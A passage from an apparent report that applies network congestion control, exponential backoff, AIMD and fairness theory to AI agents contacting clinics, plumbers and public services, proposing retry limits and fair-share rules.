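The University of Hawaii faced this problem when it built ALOHANET, a radio network that linked campuses on several islands to its main computer. The first unit went into operation in June 1971 (Abramson, 1985, *Development of the ALOHANET*). Terminals transmitted whenever they had something to send. If two transmissions overlapped, both were useless, and each terminal waited a random time before sending again.

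Transmitting without coordination is simple but wastes most of the channel. Let G be the average number of packets that terminals start in the time it takes to send one, counting repeats. A packet gets through only if no other packet starts during the packet-length before it or the packet-length after it. When starts occur at random, the chance of that is e^(−2G), so useful throughput is

G · e^(−2G)

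as a share of capacity. It peaks at G = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2e), or about 18%.

Lawrence Roberts doubled this ceiling in *ALOHA Packet System With and Without Slots* by dividing time into slots one packet long and letting terminals start sending only at the beginning of a slot. A packet can then collide only with others in its own slot, so throughput is G · e^(−G), which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when G = 1.

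Both curves fall beyond their peaks. With slots and G = 3 attempts per packet-time, only 15% of the capacity carries messages that get through. If the colliding terminals all try again soon, G rises further. This is congestion collapse without a queue, caused entirely by collisions between messages.

### Ethernet's doubling delays

Robert Metcalfe spent several months with the ALOHA group before he and David Boggs developed Ethernet, the standard local network for offices, at Xerox. Their paper *Ethernet* describes a shared cable with no central control. An Ethernet computer listens before it sends and stops as soon as it detects a collision, so it wastes less time than an ALOHA terminal.

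It also responds to repeated failure. After its nth collision with the same packet, the computer waits a random whole number of slots between 0 and

2^min(n, 10) − 1

and tries again. The range is 0 to 1 after the first collision, 0 to 3 after the second and 0 to 7 after the third. It stops growing at 0 to 1,023, and after 16 failed attempts the computer gives up and reports an error. This is exponential backoff: the range from which the sender draws its waiting time doubles after each failure. Simon Lam, in an account published by the University of Texas at Austin, describes an earlier, more general rule in which waits lengthen with each collision, and notes that Ethernet's doubling is a special case of it.

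Doubling the range is useful because no sender knows how many others are competing. Two computers can separate their retries within a short range, but fifty need a long one. Starting small and doubling lets them find a suitable range without counting the senders.

*A New Binary Logarithmic Arbitration Method for Ethernet* (Molle, 1994) explains that the rule also has an unfair side effect, called the capture effect. A computer that gets a packet through resets its collision count to zero, while the losers keep theirs. Suppose A has just succeeded and has another packet to send, and B has collided three times. If they now collide, A draws a wait of 0 or 1, and B draws one from 0 to 15. A goes first with probability 29/32 and B with probability 1/32; otherwise they collide again. Each further loss widens B's range, so A can hold the channel until it has nothing left to send.

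Capture has a benefit. For the shortest packets, Molle estimates that Ethernet can use about 37% of its capacity if computers compete for every packet, but about 90% if each winner sends sixteen in a row. The clinic gains similarly when one patient raises three matters in a single call. Capture is much less attractive when a commercial booking service gets through, resets its delay and rings again for its next customer, while a patient who has already failed five times is waiting out the longest delay. An agent with several errands should therefore keep its longer delay after one success, or deal with them all in one call.

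### Whether doubling prevents collapse

Mathematicians call a backoff rule stable if the channel keeps returning to a state with no senders waiting, and the average time between these returns is finite. Under an unstable rule, the backlog eventually grows without limit. Whether a rule proves stable depends heavily on what the mathematicians assume about the senders.

In *Ultimate instability of exponential back-off protocol for acknowledgment-based transmission control*, Aldous (1987) assumed an unlimited supply of users, each with one message and no limit on retries. In that model, doubling the average wait after each collision is unstable at any arrival rate above zero. The reason is easiest to see on a channel where nothing gets through. If new messages arrive at a rate of λ per slot, the number that have collided k times builds up to about λ · 2^k. Each is sent with probability 1/2^k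 in a given slot, so together they add about λ transmissions per slot. This holds for every k, so the total number of transmissions per slot keeps growing as messages reach higher collision counts, and a message is less and less likely to be sent alone.

Aldous conjectured that no other backoff rule would do better. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026) proved this in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* by showing that the system is unstable whatever waiting times a designer assigns to each number of collisions.

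Ethernet works because neither assumption holds for it. Goldberg and Lapinskas note that every backoff rule becomes stable if senders give up after any fixed number of collisions, though some messages are then lost. The original Ethernet also allowed at most 1,024 stations, each with its own queue, so no more than 1,024 packets could compete at once.

With a fixed number of queues, other rules can work better than doubling the wait after each collision. Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff (1996) showed in *Analysis of Backoff Protocols for Multiple-Access Channels* that with many equally busy stations, doubling becomes unstable once new messages exceed half of capacity. A rule whose waits grow with, say, the square of the number of collisions is stable at any load below full capacity. Jacobson and Karels had earlier favored exponential backoff, writing that "only one scheme has any hope of working"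 for a sender on an unknown network with unknown competitors.

The ranking changes again when all the messages arrive at once. *Adversarial Contention Resolution for Simple Channels* (Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2005) analyses a single burst of n messages. Doubling clears them in time proportional to n log n. Squared waits take time proportional to (n/log n)^1.5, which grows faster, because they back off too slowly for a large crowd. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't show which rule is better for a small burst.

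Patients' agents resemble Aldous's users in that each brings one matter and leaves once the clinic settles it. Many of them also arrive in a burst at opening time. Both points favour doubling the delay after each failed attempt, with a firm limit on the number of attempts. The theory supports the limit more strongly than the exact pattern of delays, since a limit makes any of these rules stable. However, a network can drop a packet and let other software deal with the error, while an agent that gives up has to tell its user, who may still need the appointment.

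### Ten agents at eight o'clock

Suppose that at opening time the clinic uses a badly designed callback line instead of receptionists. The line takes ten seconds to record a request, and if two or more calls arrive in the same ten-second slot, it loses them all. Ten agents call at exactly 8:00.

If ten agents collide at 8:00 and each tries again every minute, all ten collide again at 8:01, 8:02 and every minute after that. If they all double the delay after each attempt, the collisions become less frequent, but all ten agents still collide at 8:01, 8:03, 8:07 and 8:15. Identical agents that receive the same signal at the same time will keep acting at the same time until something makes them differ.

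Suppose each agent now chooses a slot at random, from 2 slots after the first collision, then from 4, 8, 16 and 32 after further collisions. For simplicity, agents that collide wait for the current range to end before choosing again. If k agents choose among W slots, an average of k(1 − 1/W)^(k−1) get a slot to themselves.

| Slots to choose from | Latest finish | Average number through so far |
|---|---|---|
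| 2 | 8:00:30 | about 0 |
| 4 | 8:01:10 | about 1 |
| 8 | 8:02:30 | about 4 |
| 16 | 8:05:10 | about 8 |
| 32 | 8:10:30 | nearly 10 |

Choosing at random would not have been enough on its own, because if the agents had kept choosing between two slots, they would have needed about fifty rounds on average for even one to get through.

Agents can synchronize even without a shared opening time such as eight o'clock. tianpan.co's *Agent Fleet Concurrency* describes eleven agents that started in the same second, three of which failed before completing a step. The post adds that staggering the starts may not keep agents apart for long, because agents that run on the same model take about the same time for each step and drift back together. It recommends adding randomness to every timer.

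Random delays can still leave waves of traffic. If an overloaded service refuses everyone at once, all the agents stop trying together and most come back during the same later period. An earlier warning, such as an ECN mark or a receptionist's message that gives callers different times to ring back, would let some agents slow down before the refusals began.

### Where a phone line differs

If ten agents ring the clinic when three receptionists are free, three get through. Backoff can therefore achieve different results on the clinic's real phone line than on one that loses every call when two arrive together.

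Suppose the line has no hold queue, each call takes four minutes, and agents that get a busy tone redial every minute on the minute. Three calls start at 8:00, three at 8:04, three at 8:08 and the last at 8:12. The three receptionists finish at 8:16, the earliest they could. The agents have dialled 58 times, but the 48 busy tones took up none of the receptionists' time.

Randomised doubling would cut the number of calls, but it might delay the finish, because an agent can be partway through a long wait when a line comes free. The fixed schedule makes it harder for everyone else to get an answer. Until 8:12 the agents take each line the moment it opens, so a person who dials by hand a few seconds later gets another busy tone. Longer, random delays would make the competition for lines more even but add some idle time.

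A hold queue removes most of the problem. The ten agents ring once each, wait in order, and finish at 8:16 after ten calls instead of 58. The ALOHA ceilings of 18% and 37% don't apply, because a queue holds calls that arrive while the receptionists are busy instead of losing them, and receptionists with a steady queue can work at full capacity. An agent on hold should stay there, because it would lose its place if it hung up and rang again.

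On a line with a queue, the retry timer is the more relevant tool because it limits the repeat calls that reach a person. Collision theory is the wrong guide to most decisions there, but random timing still helps spread out calls that aren't urgent. If 45 agents with billing questions all call at 8:00, the last one waits 56 minutes and delays any patient who calls after it. If the same calls were spread at random over an eight-hour day, they would average fewer than six an hour.

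### Rules for calls, emails and bookings

A backoff norm is a shared rule on retries and sending rates that agents are expected to follow. For human channels, its most useful clause would limit an agent to one open request per matter. Jacobson and Karels based their repairs on a similar principle, that a sender with a full load in transit should not add a new packet until an old one has left. An agent that has emailed a clinic about a blood test should not also phone or fill in the web form. If it has a good reason to change channels, it should quote the first request's reference number and withdraw that request.

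The agent should also honour any time the clinic gives. If the clinic promises a callback by Tuesday at five, the agent should ask nothing before then and may send one short query afterwards. If a stated time seems unreasonably long, the agent can tell its user and let the user decide, which limits the harm when someone overstates the wait.

If the owner gives no time, an agent could start with the following illustrative values. A channel owner with records of its own reply times should replace them.

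| Situation | First step | Later attempts | When to stop and tell the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy tone | Wait a random time of up to 2 minutes | Double the range each time | After 6 calls |
| On hold | Stay in the queue | None | When the line closes, or the user cancels |
| Voicemail or callback request | Wait one working day | Wait two more days | After 2 reminders |
| Email | Wait three working days | Wait six more days | After 2 reminders |
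| Booking page that doesn't respond | Check whether the booking exists | Retry with the same reference, after a random, doubling wait | After 5 attempts |

An agent that redials after each busy tone would make six calls within about an hour, since the five waits between them total at most 62 minutes. Longer gaps also help with requests that stay open. For a matter that takes twenty opening hours, gaps of 4, 8 and 16 hours would reduce the status calls from five in the earlier example to two, at hours 4 and 12. If every agent did this, useful throughput would rise from about 13 matters an hour to 22.5, and waits would then start to shorten.

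Bender and colleagues list email retransmission among the uses of exponential backoff, but that concerns a mail server trying to reach another server. Once the message has arrived in the clinic's inbox, the mail system doesn't help if a person hasn't read it yet.

Retrying a booking carries a different risk, because the page can fail after recording the appointment but before confirming it. An agent that tries again may then book two appointments and deprive another patient of one. If the agent sends the same reference number with every attempt, the booking system can recognise the repeat and return the original appointment.

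These waits would be dangerous for some requests. If a patient has chest pain, the agent should tell them at once to ring the emergency number, rather than double its delay and try again. For urgent problems that are not emergencies, it should use the clinic's urgent line if there is one, or pass the call to the patient, who can answer a nurse's questions.

When a request has a legal deadline, the agent should schedule its reminders backwards from that deadline. Suppose a benefits appeal is due on Friday, and the agent emails the office on Monday morning to ask for a missing form. Under the email rule, it would send its first reminder on Thursday and its second more than a week later, after the right to appeal had expired. It should ask again on Tuesday, warn the user on Wednesday, and leave enough time to file by another route that gives proof of receipt.

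Any exception for urgency gives agents a reason to call everything urgent. A deadline printed on an official letter is easy to check, and a clinic can ask a nurse to assess a medical claim, but an agent should not be able to skip the wait just by saying "my user needs this today."

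## Limiting how much each user's agent may send

An agent can follow every retry rule and still send too much, because retry timers only limit how often it repeats itself. It can call twelve plumbers at once about one dripping tap, and a company whose agents serve thousands of patients can fill a clinic's phone line with first calls alone. Ongoing traffic therefore needs a separate limit on volume.

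### A cap on unanswered requests

The Internet limits volume by capping how much unacknowledged data each sender may have at any moment. *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) gives the standard rules for TCP, the protocol that delivers web pages, emails and files complete and in order. A TCP sender keeps a number called the congestion window, and may send new data only while the unacknowledged amount is below that number. The receiver can announce its own limit, and the sender must obey whichever is lower.

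A window slows the sender automatically when answers slow down. A sender with a window of W that waits an average time T for each answer sends at a rate of W/T (Le Boudec, 2021, *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*). Suppose a window lets a booking service have eight unanswered requests at the clinic. If the clinic answers in two hours, the service can send four new requests an hour. If answers start to take four hours, it can send only two an hour.

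The rule that a patient's agent may have only one open request per matter is a window of one. Such a limit doesn't protect the plumbers, because each of the twelve is a separate channel and gets only one message. Their window has to cover the whole job. An agent might be allowed at most three open requests for quotes per job, and contact a fourth plumber only when one of the three declines or fails to reply in time.

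### Starting small

A new sender has no estimate of how large a window the channel can handle, so TCP begins with a phase called slow start. The window starts at no more than two to four packets, depending on their size, and grows by about one packet for each one acknowledged, which roughly doubles it every round trip. Le Boudec points out that only the starting point is slow. Once the window reaches a threshold, it grows by only about one packet per round trip.

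The sender then backs off by an amount that depends on how it detects congestion. If its timer runs out, it sets the threshold to half the data it had in transit, shrinks the window to one packet and repeats slow start. If one packet is missing but later ones are still arriving, the congestion is probably milder, and the sender roughly halves its window. Allman and colleagues let a sender be more cautious than these rules require but never more aggressive.

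The household's agent could use slow start too. It would contact one plumber, then two more, then four more, and stop as soon as it had an acceptable quote. Three rounds would reach seven plumbers, and if the first one offered a good price, the other eleven would not be interrupted. The user would wait longer, perhaps a day per round, which is reasonable for a dripping tap but not for a burst pipe.

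Vendors, the companies that supply agents, could apply the same idea when they release a calling feature. A vendor might allow its agents a total of two calls to any one clinic in the first hour, then double that number each hour while the line stayed clear. The limit would reach 32 calls an hour after four doublings, which is fast enough for the vendor's customers and still gives the clinic time to signal that it is getting busy before its line fills up.

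### Why halving evens out the shares

After slow start, TCP uses AIMD, which raises the sending rate by a fixed step and cuts it by a fixed fraction when congestion appears. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, explained why this particular combination works. They wanted a rule that would lead users to fill a shared link and split it equally, even though each user knows only its own rate and whether the link is overloaded. They concentrated on linear rules, in which a user with rate x moves next to

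a + b·x

with one pair of values for a and b when the link has room, and another pair when it is overloaded.

Suppose agents from two vendors call the clinic, which can handle 45 calls an hour. Vendor A starts at 35 calls an hour and vendor B at 5. Each raises its rate by 5 calls an hour while the total is 45 or less, and halves it when the total is higher.

| Step | Vendor A | Vendor B | Total | Gap |
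|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35 | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| One increase | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Halve | 20 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Three increases | 35 | 20 | 55 | 15 |
| Halve | 17.5 | 10 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Two increases | 27.5 | 20 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| Halve | 13.75 | 10 | 23.75 | 3.75 |

Adding the same number to both vendors' sending rates doesn't change the gap between them, but halving both rates halves the gap. After enough rounds, the two vendors send at about the same rate, even though neither knows the other exists.

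If both vendors subtracted 5 instead of halving, their rates would never become equal. They would go from 40 and 10 back to 35 and 5, and alternate between those two pairs forever. If they used percentages for both increases and cuts, A would always make seven times as many calls as B. Chiu and Jain proved that, when users have only this yes-or-no signal, a linear rule has to cut by a fraction and include a fixed amount in each increase to make their rates equal. A purely fixed increase does this fastest.

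Halving the call rate leaves the receptionists idle some of the time. Between the first two cuts, the clinic gets 25, 35, 45 and then 55 calls an hour, an average of 40. Even if a queue carries the last ten calls over to the next hour, the receptionists are free for about a ninth of the time. Cutting by a fifth would waste less time, but it would take three cuts to close the gap about as much as one halving does.

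Chiu and Jain also assumed that all users get the same signal at the same time and react before the next one. They warned that their result may fail when some users get the signal much later or less often than others. Consumer agents are likely to differ this way, since one vendor's agents may check the clinic's status every ten minutes and another's only once a day. If each agent adds a call per check, those that check more often will get far more of the line. TCP has a similar bias in favour of senders with short round trips. A norm for agents should therefore define the increase per hour rather than per check.

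AIMD also works only for senders with many requests, since a patient with one question has no sending rate to reduce. TCP has the same limitation, and Le Boudec notes that its congestion control affects only long-lasting transfers. At the clinic, AIMD would suit a vendor that pools its users' calls. The vendor would hold back calls above its current rate, so they would wait on its own computers without taking up a receptionist's time.

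### Fair shares of one line

Equal rates are easy to check. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proposed an index for the purpose, now known as Jain's index. For n users with rates x₁ to xₙ, it is

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

The index is 1 when all rates are equal. If k of the n users share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it is k/n. For the two vendors, it starts at 0.64 and rises to 0.74, 0.93 and 0.98 over the three cycles in the table. The index rises only when the rates increase, because halving both rates leaves their ratio unchanged.

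An equal split is a poor target when users want different amounts. Suppose three users want 5, 15 and 40 calls an hour on a line that can take 45. An equal split gives each user 15, but the one who wants 5 would leave 10 unused.

Max-min fairness addresses this by giving priority to the smallest shares. An allocation is max-min fair if nobody's share can grow without shrinking the share of someone who has the same amount or less. Le Boudec describes a way to find such an allocation, called water-filling, which raises everyone's share together and stops raising a user's share when they have enough or their line is full. Here, all three shares rise to 5, where the smallest user's stops. The other two rise to 15, where the middle user's stops. The last user gets the rest, so the shares are 5, 15 and 25.

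This allocation scores only 0.77 on Jain's index, although the two smaller users get everything they asked for. The index is therefore misleading unless users want similar amounts. It also doesn't measure shortage, since two patients who each get one call a week score a perfect 1 even if both need more.

### When one person needs two services

When people share one scarce resource, the usual fairness criteria all recommend the same split. They differ when some people need more than one scarce resource. Suppose a physiotherapist and an interpreter each have 12 appointments a day, and there are three equally large groups of patients. One group needs both at once, one needs only the physiotherapist, and one needs only the interpreter. Each group could fill all 12 appointments.

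Max-min fairness gives every group 6 appointments, or half of what each service can offer. But each appointment for the group that needs both services takes up two people's time. If that group gave up two appointments, each of the other groups could have two more.

Proportional fairness takes this into account. The mathematician Frank Kelly brought a weighted form of it into network theory in 1997. An allocation x is proportionally fair if every possible alternative y satisfies

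(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ ≤ 0

In words, no change can produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Le Boudec proves that the allocation that satisfies this is the one that maximises the sum of the logarithms, ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ. If the group that needs both services gets a share x of each, the others get 1 − x, so the quantity to maximise is

ln x + 2 ln(1 − x)

Its slope is zero when 1/x = 2/(1 − x), which gives x = 1/3. That group gets 4 appointments and each of the others gets 8.

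A single formula covers both criteria and others between them. It gives a user with rate r a utility of

r^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

or ln r when α = 1, and picks the allocation with the largest total utility. Engineers call the results alpha-fair. A higher α gives more weight to whoever has least:

| α | Criterion | Need both | Physiotherapist only | Interpreter only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
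| 0 | Largest total | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | Proportional | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | Minimum potential delay | about 5 | about 7 | about 7 | about 19 |
| No limit | Max-min | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

*An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* (2009) uses five axioms to derive a family of measures that includes alpha-fairness and Jain's index. It also interprets the common claim that a larger α is fairer. However, mathematics alone can't determine which α to use. Proportional fairness makes sense for a courier firm, where a customer who ties up two vans can reasonably expect fewer deliveries. At a public clinic, it would give the fewest appointments to patients who need an interpreter to see a physiotherapist. Max-min fairness seems better there, even though it means two fewer appointments a day in total.

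### Turning a wait into a sending rate

Chiu and Jain's users learn only whether the link is overloaded. A clinic can give agents more information by publishing its current wait, which they could then convert into a sending rate using a shared formula. Agarwal and colleagues, in work for the 2026 networking conference NINeS, call such a formula a contract. All agents that use the same formula and see the same wait will aim for the same rate, even though none can count its competitors.

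The choice of formula has consequences that no later tuning can remove. Agarwal and colleagues show that it determines how fair the shares are, how much an error in the signal matters, how fast congestion grows as senders join, and how wide a range of rates the system can support. Consider two formulas for the clinic, where w is the wait in minutes and the result is a vendor's calls per hour:

| | Gradual: 450/w | Steep: 4,500/w² |
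|---|---|---|
| Wait with one vendor | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Wait with four vendors | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Response of a vendor that misreads 10 minutes as 20 | Sends half its proper rate | Sends a quarter |
| Rate for an errand that must pass two equal queues | Half of the others' | A quarter of the others' |
| Range of rates for waits of 5 to 60 minutes | 12 to 1 | 144 to 1 |

The gradual formula is fairer and more tolerant of errors, but callers wait longer and it covers a narrower range of rates. It produces proportional fairness. An even gentler formula, based on the square root of the wait, comes closer to max-min fairness, but four vendors would then raise the wait from 10 minutes to 160.

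That would be bad for people who call the clinic themselves, since they would sit through the wait that vendors use as a signal. The clinic can instead publish a separate "busy number" and raise it until the calls fit its capacity. Agents would respond to that number instead of the wait, which could stay short. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar workaround for networks, in which routers mark more packets without letting the queue grow. They also note that senders don't need a contract if the network keeps the shares fair, as some queue designs do.

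With a shared formula, vendors no longer need AIMD. They can move towards the target rate in large proportional steps and still end up with equal rates, because each stops adjusting only when it reaches the target. Agarwal and colleagues found that this method reaches an equal split much faster.

A fixed limit on waiting time can be unfair to agents that must go through more than one queue. Suppose every agent raises its calling rate when its total wait is below 30 minutes and cuts it when the wait is longer. Agents that go through only one queue will keep that queue's wait between about 15 and 30 minutes. An agent that must go through a hospital switchboard and then a busy department faces two such waits, which together almost always exceed 30 minutes, so it will keep cutting its rate until it hardly calls at all. Agarwal and colleagues found this fault in several recent network designs.

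The predictions matched simulations closely, but software doesn't always follow the rule its designers intended. Agarwal and colleagues ran 15 existing congestion-control programs, and seven of them divided a link unequally even when every sender used the same program. In one test, four identical senders got between 8 and 46 megabits per second. They also found an algebra mistake in Linux that, for 17 years, had turned a gradual formula into a steep one under some conditions. A vendor could make a similar mistake with a clinic's formula without either of them noticing.

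The analysis assumes that all senders use the same formula, but rival vendors may not. *Don't Hate the Player, Hate the Game* (Thaker, Zaharia and Hashimoto, 2021) cites measurements of networks where senders use different formulas. BBR, a widely used program, takes a fixed proportion of a link no matter how many senders using an older program share it. NewReno, another program, can drive a more cautious competitor's rate to zero. The paper therefore proposes ensuring that every sender keeps some share, a more modest goal than equality. In its model, a voice call and a file transfer could safely share a link, but Thaker and colleagues could not guarantee a share for a video meeting that tolerates very little delay. A clinic can offer this kind of guarantee directly by letting every patient have one open request, however busy the clinic is.

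### Equal shares among whom?

AIMD brought the two vendors to an equal split, which may have been a mistake. If vendor A serves seven times as many patients as vendor B, the original 35 and 5 calls an hour gave every patient the same share. With an equal split, each of A's patients gets a seventh as much as each of B's. To preserve the original ratio, A would have to add seven calls for every one that B adds, which gives A a reason to exaggerate its patient count.

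Internet engineers argued about the same question in 2007. TCP tends to give equal rates to connections (or "flows") that share a bottleneck, and many engineers regarded that as fair. In *Flow Rate Fairness*, Briscoe called the idea "bonkers". A flow is just a transfer between two programs, and Briscoe saw no reason why transfers should have equal rights. He compared flow fairness to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, even if some people get more boxes than others.

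The practical objection is that anyone can open more flows. If the clinic's line gives each agent an equal share, someone who runs nine agents against another person's one gets 90% of it. Max-min fairness doesn't prevent this. In the example with demands of 5, 15 and 40, the largest user gets 25 calls an hour. If that user splits into eight agents that want 5 calls each, the clinic gives each of the ten agents 4.5. The largest user's total rises to 36 calls, and the middle user's drops from 15 to 4.5.

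People can also gain by cooperating. Briscoe describes three pairs of computers that relay parts of each other's data, so that a congested link carries nine flows instead of three. Three households could do the same if each household's agent rang the clinic for all three.

A rule that divides a resource equally at each moment has another loophole, because it ignores what people got earlier. Briscoe imagines a refugee camp where helpers divide each loaf equally among the people in the queue. Most of the people change from one loaf to the next, but one person is there every time. The helpers can't tell whether that person is needy or greedy unless they know something about the person's history.

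Briscoe instead proposes measuring the burden that each user imposes on others. His measure, congestion volume, is the amount a user sends multiplied by the fraction of traffic that exceeds capacity at the time. If the clinic gets 60 calls in an hour and can handle 45, the excess is 15 out of 60, or 25%. A vendor that made 40 of the calls has a congestion volume of 10, and one that made 20 has a volume of 5. Calls on a quiet afternoon, when the clinic can handle them all, add nothing. Splitting calls among several agents doesn't reduce a vendor's total, because nine agents that make 40 calls between them cause as much congestion as one agent that makes all 40.

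This would work well for a booking service, which could move routine calls to the afternoon. It is less suitable for patients, because someone who wakes up ill has to ring at the busiest time, and someone with a chronic illness has to do so often. Briscoe argues that it is generally fair enough if people cover the costs of their actions, and that fairness on a network need not depend on how much each person benefits. That argument is much weaker for medical care than for downloads, and Briscoe accepts that people sometimes expect equality in life's essentials. His scheme would let an organisation divide its own allowance by a different rule, as a university might among its students.

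### The replies to Briscoe

Floyd and Allman (2008) responded to Briscoe in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* without trying to refute him point by point. They defended rough equality between flows on practical grounds. It needs no new network equipment or contracts between companies, it gives everyone a reasonable chance of some capacity, and it had worked for about 20 years. They also doubted that most people wanted an Internet on which "you get what you pay for", Briscoe's summary of fairness in the wider economy.

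Floyd and Allman conceded that equal flow rates are hard to enforce and that engineers don't agree on what counts as a flow. Meanwhile, software makers had set their own limits. The web standard of the time recommended that browsers keep no more than two lasting connections to any server, and Windows XP Home allowed five simultaneous peer-to-peer connections. These limits are crude, as a cap of three open quote requests per job would be, but they show that a cap can be useful before people agree on a theory of fairness.

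Antonov (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, objected that Internet providers want to maximise profit, so they would rather give their most profitable customers a larger share than divide costs fairly. A private clinic might likewise favour the patients who bring in the most money.

There was more agreement about the weakness of counting flows. In *why fair sharing?*, Wroclawski (2007) quotes the researcher Sergey Gorinsky, who wanted to link fairness to the people behind the traffic but thought this would need a very different network. In a later mailing-list exchange, *opening multiple TCP connections getting popular* (2007), Joe Touch argued, and Briscoe agreed, that any fair system needs a way to count users, because otherwise people can cheat by opening more connections.

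A clinic has to find out which patient a call concerns before it can book anything, whereas a router has no practical way of knowing which flows belong to the same person.

### Agents, people, matters and need

Suppose three people want to reach the clinic on a busy morning. One has nine agents and two questions. Another has one agent and is calling about three children, each with a different illness. The last has no agent and is ringing in person about an infection that is getting worse. What each of them gets depends on what the clinic counts:

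| Equal shares for each | Nine agents, two questions | One agent, three children | No agent, one infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or human caller | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Person who calls | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Patient | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Matter | 33% | 50% | 17% |

Setting the limit per agent is the worst option, because people could then send more by running more agents. Setting it per caller removes that advantage but gives the parent of three the same allowance as someone with a single question. It would be even harsher on a carer who calls on behalf of a dozen nursing home residents.

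Counting patients solves both problems, and the clinic can use the records it already has. A plumber has no such records, but counting job addresses would work almost as well. The owner of a channel that people can use anonymously would first need some proof of identity.

A limit on the number of matters fits how the clinic measures throughput, but agents could split one matter into several. A sore knee might become three requests, about pain, a scan and a prescription. A receptionist can merge these if they arrive with the same patient number. Merging is harder for an agency such as the CFPB, where someone can honestly file three complaints about one error.

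None of the percentages reflects need. The person with the infection should probably speak to somebody first, but does no better than anyone else under any of the four rules. The fairness formulas can include need as a weight. In weighted proportional fairness, for example, the clinic would maximise

w₁ ln x₁ + … + wₙ ln xₙ

with a larger weight w for a more urgent patient. On a single line, someone with a weight of 2 gets twice the share of someone with a weight of 1. But as Briscoe points out, a weight means little if users can choose their own, so the clinic would have to set it.

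For most clinics, a combination would work better than any single unit. Staff would take urgent cases first. For other cases, each patient would have an equal claim on the line, with one open request per matter. Each patient would also have a small limit on open matters, perhaps three, which staff could raise for someone with several illnesses. Vendors would use AIMD to set the total rate of routine calls, and each increase would be proportional to the number of patients with open matters. The clinic can check that number against its own records, which removes most of the benefit of exaggerating it.

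### People who have no agent

Equal rules for agents don't help someone who has none. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three gaps: whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. These gaps can reinforce each other, so a wealthy user may have several excellent agents while a poorer user has one weak one. Some people will also refuse on principle to use an agent.

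Suppose the clinic gives each cancelled appointment to the first patient who asks after it becomes free. One patient's agent checks every ten minutes, or 48 times in an eight-hour day, while another patient phones twice. The patient who phones gets the appointment only if it has become free since the agent's last check, which was five minutes earlier on average. Two calls therefore cover about 10 minutes out of 480, which gives that patient roughly a 2% chance.

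If the clinic allowed each patient two checks a day, their chances would be about equal. A waiting list would be better, because both patients would ask once and the clinic would contact whoever was next. It should contact the patient without an agent in a way that suits them and give them enough time to reply. An agent can accept an offer in seconds, while someone on a factory shift may not see a message until the evening.

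Sharp and colleagues warn that public services may adapt to agents in ways that disadvantage people without one. A clinic could do this unintentionally by offering cancelled appointments solely through a booking page that only software can watch all day. They also think agents could reduce inequality if public bodies or charities provide good ones to fill in forms and pursue benefits for people who struggle with bureaucracy. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate which effect will be larger. As long as agents that make phone calls, such as Muse, require a subscription, the people who most need help with hold queues may be the least able to pay for it.

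Reserving some phone lines for human callers would protect people without agents for a while, but as with hanging up on agents, vendors could disguise their agents and some disabled patients would lose their means of reaching the clinic. If the clinic counts patients instead, it doesn't need to know who or what is calling. A patient would have the same place on the list whether they rang themselves, used an agent or asked a neighbour to call.

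## Testing whether agents gain by ignoring the rules

Retry timers and sending limits work only if agents follow them, and an agent may get better results for its user by ignoring them. A clinic can ask every agent to leave one request and wait for an answer, but an agent's incentive to comply depends on what it would gain by calling again.

### The retry game at the clinic

Suppose the agents of 60 patients have each left one request by the time the clinic opens at eight. The three receptionists can settle 45 of them in the first hour, at four minutes each. An agent that ignores the rule rings again to ask about its request, which takes a receptionist two minutes. Suppose also that the receptionists deal first with patients they have just heard about, as busy people often do. A patient's chance of an answer by nine o'clock is then:

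| | The other 59 agents wait | The other 59 ring again |
|---|---|---|
| This patient's agent waits | 75% | 0% |
| This patient's agent rings again | about 100% | 25% |

Ringing again adds 25 percentage points to a patient's chance in either column, and more if only some of the others ring again, so an agent that serves only its own patient should always ring again. If all 60 agents do so, the extra calls take up 120 of the receptionists' 180 minutes. The receptionists then settle 15 requests instead of 45, and every patient's chance drops from 75% to 25%.

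Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each player does better by breaking the rule, yet all end up worse off than if everyone had kept it. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Park's university lecture notes, *Congestion Control*, give a version for two senders on a network. If both slow down, each gets 5 megabits per second. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 9. If neither does, each gets 3.

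At the clinic, hardly anyone would notice the first agent to break the rule. Its call takes two minutes of the receptionists' time, half of what they need to handle one request. The agent's patient gains 25 points, and each of the other 59 patients loses little more than one point.

Calling again is tempting partly because the receptionists tend to favour whoever rang last. A second call would gain nothing if they took requests strictly in order of arrival.

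A vendor largely decides in advance whether its agents will ignore the rules, when it sets how persistent they will be. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) analyses this stage as a game between the people who deploy agents. In its invented example, two parties bargaining over a contract each choose a strong or a cheap model, and one can also add a market-price tool. Acting in their own interest, both choose the cheap model, one adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23.

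Banning the tool raises the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party that loses the tool ends up with 3.85, slightly less than before. Similarly, a ban on repeat calls could help patients as a group, but a vendor whose selling point is persistence might resist it.

### What selfish senders do to a network

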